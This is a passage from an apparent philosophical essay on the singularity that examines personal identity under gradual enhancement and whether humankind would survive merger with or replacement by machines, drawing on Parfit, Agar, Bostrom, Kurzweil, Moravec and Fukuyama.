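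Parfit finds this very hard to believe. An indivisible soul could explain it, but he thinks we would then expect the patient's whole personality to change suddenly at some point, and we have no evidence that it would. One could insist, as with other vague terms, that there is a sharp limit nobody can find. That would be alarming for someone considering enhancement. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it, and asking them afterwards would not help if whoever woke up had enough of the old memories to say that all was well.

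Parfit concludes that for operations in the middle of the range, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer. He compares it to asking whether he still has the same audio system after replacing half the components. A court might rule that a person survives if surgeons replace less than half of the body, but it would be making a decision, not discovering a fact. Once we knew which cells, memories and traits would remain, we would know everything that was going to happen.

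Many people find this impossible to accept about themselves. If the person who wakes up tomorrow will be in agony, it seems that I will either feel it or not, and that it can't be partly my pain. Parfit admits that this belief is very hard to shake. He also argues that if being the same person just consists in certain other facts, only those other facts can matter. Mark Johnston objects that if everything consists in facts about particles, and no particle matters in itself, the same reasoning would show that nothing matters. Parfit replies that someone who knew how every particle in a body moved could still fail to understand the person, whereas someone who knew all the physical and psychological links would have nothing left to learn except how to use the word "same".

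The operations in the Combined Spectrum are alternatives, and Parfit would undergo only one. Enhancement would be more like a series of small operations over many years. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives gradual enhancement if each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. That condition sets no limit on the total change. A patient who became slightly more like Garbo every month could meet it at every stage and, by that standard, survive as someone with none of their original memories or traits. Schneider's customer could survive in the same way as a superintelligence that has none of the customer's original memories or traits.

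Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal identity* that identity is all or nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree. On that view, the customer's survival until 2600 could be real and still be worth very little to the person who bought the first implant. Ordinary lives contain a mild version of this. An eighty-year-old may share almost nothing with the child of ten she once was, but as Wiley and Koene remark, we don't think that children die in order to become adults. Most children want to grow up, though, and can see from the adults around them roughly what they will become, while the first people to take Schneider's path would have no such examples.

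## Whether humankind would remain itself

Von Neumann spoke of a singularity "in the history of the race", meaning humankind. The survival of individual people doesn't determine whether humankind survives. Nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive now, yet humankind has continued. Conversely, eight billion people might each survive a gradual enhancement and together become something that nobody today would call humankind.

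### What would have to continue

The obvious way to define humankind is as a biological species. Many biologists define a species as a group whose members can have fertile offspring with one another. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses a version of this definition in *Humanity's End*. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar also requires that members normally want to reproduce with each other.

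Most biologists also require members of a species to share descent. An animal on Mars that was genetically identical to a cat would not be a cat, because none of its ancestors were cats. By the same criterion, no person could leave the human species, since surgeons might change someone's body and genes but not their ancestry.

Neither definition fits what people fear losing. Genetic engineers might rearrange some children's chromosomes so that they could have fertile children only with one another. They might look, think and behave like everyone else, but by the interbreeding test they would be a new species. If everyone changed together, the human lineage would never branch, and our descendants could count as *Homo sapiens* however strange they became.

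The Californian salamander *Ensatina* illustrates a further problem with interbreeding as a test of species. Its populations form a ring around the Central Valley, and neighbours interbreed most of the way round, but where the two ends meet in the south they hardly ever do. Human generations could form a similar chain in time, with each one able to breed with the next but the last unable to breed with the first.

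The other candidates are not biological. One is a culture, meaning the languages, skills, stories and institutions that each generation hands to the next. Another is a set of values, and a third is a self-governing community. Humankind has never had a single government, so continuity in this last sense would require only that people, in one group or another, keep making the decisions that shape human lives.

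Becoming posthuman need not break any of these. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far greater than any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three: staying healthy and active, thinking, and enjoying life and responding well to other people. A woman who stayed healthy until she was 300 would be posthuman, even if she were ordinary in every other way.

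### Heirs and successors

Kurzweil expects the merger of people and machines to produce a world that is "still human". In *The Six Epochs*, he argues that ours is the species that inherently seeks to go beyond its limits, and that this quality will remain. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he also argues that machine intelligence should count as human because it comes entirely from human-machine civilisation and will rely at least partly on a man-made version of a working human brain.

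Descent from our civilisation is too broad a test of what is human, since jet engines also meet it. The condition about the brain is more informative, but the AI systems of 2026 meet it loosely at best, because engineers trained them largely on human writing and did not copy them from brains. Restlessness is also a poor test, because it would exclude contented people and might include ambitious corporations.

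Kurzweil concedes in the same article that we will be "less human from a literal standpoint". The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his more recent forecast that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". In a mind extended a millionfold, the original brain would supply one part in a million. This doesn't trouble Kurzweil, because he cares more about the origin of the whole than the proportions, but anyone who thinks that humanity lies in the biological part would find only a trace of it.

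In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec writes that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

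Children, however, prevent extinction. If robots took people's place, there would be no more human children, so the comparison works only if the robots count as the children. They would inherit our culture but not our genes. In a later book that Kurzweil quotes, Moravec counts them as our children because they will learn our skills and share our goals and values.

In Agar's defence, Bronstein suggests defining a species as a group engaged in a common act of "social reproduction". This excludes chimpanzees, because people and chimpanzees do not bring up their young into a shared way of life. But the definition would seem to include robots that people had taught and raised, so it may end up supporting Moravec.

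Even so, the family connection might not last. Moravec imagines people who give up their legal standing as humans, including the rights to vote and to live on Earth, in return for a payment and complete freedom in space. They redesign themselves and trade designs with robot companies that have outlived their owners, until it becomes hard to tell which of them were once human. Descent would then no longer identify a human group.

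Vinge predicted that soon after superhuman intelligence arrived, "the human era will be ended". A group's era can end while its descendants survive. The age of the dinosaurs ended 66 million years ago, but about 10,000 living species of birds descend from them. Vinge and Kurzweil could therefore expect the same events and disagree only about whether the beings in charge afterwards would be human.

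### What enhancement might cost

In *Transhumanism* (2004), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equality would suffer first. He says equal rights rest on a belief in a shared human essence, which outweighs differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence. He asks what rights people who alter that essence will claim over those left behind.

It is unclear why greater intelligence should destroy an essence that already outweighs differences in intelligence. The history Fukuyama cites, in which women and black Americans gradually won recognition as equals, also shows that the group recognized as equal can grow. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) would extend it again with a concept of dignity that covers posthumans. This leaves unanswered the worry that posthumans might be powerful enough to decide whether their own concept of dignity covered us.

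Fukuyama also argues that human traits are so closely connected that nobody can change one and foresee the result. Without jealousy, he says, we would never feel love. People already differ greatly in how jealous they are, and less jealous people don't obviously love less, but his general warning about side effects doesn't depend on this example.

Agar makes no claim that human lives are objectively better. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, sees nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman, or a chimpanzee. He objects to radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far above present human levels, because much of what we value assumes human-level abilities. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they tell us about human beings, and a mind far above ours might find them trivial. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist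 Argument* (2011) reconstructs his earlier argument in roughly these steps:

1. People should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what may not.
2. Experiences that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings of another species.
4. It may therefore create lives that lack value for human beings, so people should not pursue it.

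Agar's argument depends heavily on the word "may". He relies on a precautionary principle, by which even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough to hold back. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this principle is only a template until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what to do in response. The post also doubts that the boundary between species matters so much morally. The example of the children with rearranged chromosomes supports that doubt, because they would cross the boundary without losing anything of value. Agar's point about Austen still holds, since it depends on abilities and not on species.

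Bostrom's discussion of ways of life contains the best reply. Needing sleep gives a person a reason to sleep, but not a reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need it. If our interest in Austen is like our interest in sleep, nothing is lost when our descendants outgrow it. Love for a spouse seems different, because most people who feel it don't want to become someone who no longer does. Bostrom accepts that people can have commitments of this kind, so the dispute is about how much of human life resembles love rather than sleep.

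In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) tries to avoid the loss by spreading enhancement over many generations. Each generation makes a moderate improvement, waits until it has become normal, and then makes another. Nobody may receive a new enhancement that goes far beyond their own baseline, measured from the age of two. Children get the accumulated improvements before birth or in their first years, so no one experiences a great leap. If each generation gained 15 per cent on its parents, the twentieth would have 16 times the original ability after about 500 years.

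On gradual change, Agar argues that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. The comparison fits a single life better than a series of generations, because someone with dementia loses abilities they once had, while nobody in Brennan's scheme does. But an ability can disappear over generations without any individual losing it. The last native speaker of Manx, the language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974. Its speakers had not forgotten it, but most of their children had grown up with English. Fukuyama would add that small steps are part of the danger, because each looks reasonable by itself.

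### Three possible futures

The table applies each candidate to three futures. In the first, everyone follows Brennan's scheme. In the second, people stay as they are while machines do everything important. In the third, uploads who remember being human replace all biological people.

| What has to continue | Enhancement over generations | Unchanged people, machines in charge of the work | Uploads replace people |
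| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interbreeding | Between neighbouring generations, but perhaps not from first to last | Continues | Ends |
| Biological lineage | Continues unless the population splits | Continues | Ends |
| Culture | Continues if each generation teaches the next | Continues, though machines may create most of what is new | Continues at first |
| Values | May drift until few are left | Continue, but may influence little | Continue at first |
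| Self-government | Continues | Depends on whether people's decisions still have force | Continues if uploads govern themselves |

Under the biological tests, the unchanged people count as humankind and the uploads do not, but a test of self-government could give the opposite result. Moravec describes a comfortable version of the second future, in which robot companies pay taxes, voters gradually lower the retirement age towards birth, and nearly everyone lives on a pension. If people still controlled the companies through their votes, humankind would pass every test in the table despite doing none of the work. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that voters could keep that control.

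Uploads might keep a culture going for a long time, but a community that grew by copying adults would have nobody to bring up and would no longer hand anything down.

If some families refused enhancement, the first future would become harder to judge. The German biologist Willi Hennig proposed a strict rule that a species ends whenever it splits in two. Under that rule, the old species would be extinct even if half the population had not changed. A similar oddity arises in theories of personal identity when a copy exists beside the original.

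Shared values are the least stable test of whether humankind remains itself. If each generation kept 95 per cent of its parents' values, only 36 per cent would remain after twenty generations. Few Europeans now share the views of 1526 on heresy or obedience to a lord, and those views changed without human enhancement. If shared values defined humankind, it might already have been replaced several times.

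### Identity as a criterion for the singularity

Time (2011) came close to defining the singularity as a break in human identity. The article lists several possible outcomes, including cyborgs, uploading and annihilation by machines. It says they all involve transforming our species into something that people of 2011 would no longer recognise, and it calls this transformation the Singularity. Annihilation doesn't belong on the list, because extinction doesn't transform a species into something else.

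A criterion of this kind would explain why the threshold matters. Growth of 30 per cent a year is important mainly because of what it might do to people, whereas a change in humankind is important in itself. The criterion would also exclude the Industrial Revolution, which changed how people lived but not what they were. A baby born in 1700 and raised in 2000 would have become an ordinary modern adult. Finally, the criterion would include a singularity brought about by medicine.

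Requiring a change in human identity would exclude some of the clearest cases. If machines overtook people at all intellectual work within a year and then ran science and industry, Good and Vinge would both call that a singularity, even if human identity had not changed in any biological sense. A defender of the criterion could reply that humankind had lost its identity because it no longer governed itself, but that would make the criterion nearly the same as a point of no return.

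It would also include changes that involve no acceleration. A Mars colony that had no contact with Earth for many thousands of years might become a separate species through ordinary evolution.

The vagueness of "human" is also a problem. A review of Agar's later book *Truly Human Enhancement* points out that, by eighteenth-century standards, computers have already enhanced our intellectual abilities enormously. If we exclude computers because they are tools and not part of the person, the date of the singularity could depend on whether a device that does the same job is inside or outside the skull. People also couldn't settle the matter by waiting to see how they felt afterwards. *Destiny and Desire* warns that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it, so the enhanced might sincerely call themselves human while those who had refused disagreed.

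Bostrom's definition gives a more testable version, in which the singularity begins when most people have a posthuman capacity. The phrase "greatly exceeding" in that definition still has to be given a number, and some capacities would take a long time to confirm. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years. If doctors in 2030 gave 40-year-olds a treatment that would keep them healthy until 150, none of them would pass that record before 2112. If the treatment worked, the singularity would have begun more than 80 years before then, and the patients might have spent those years living much as their parents did.
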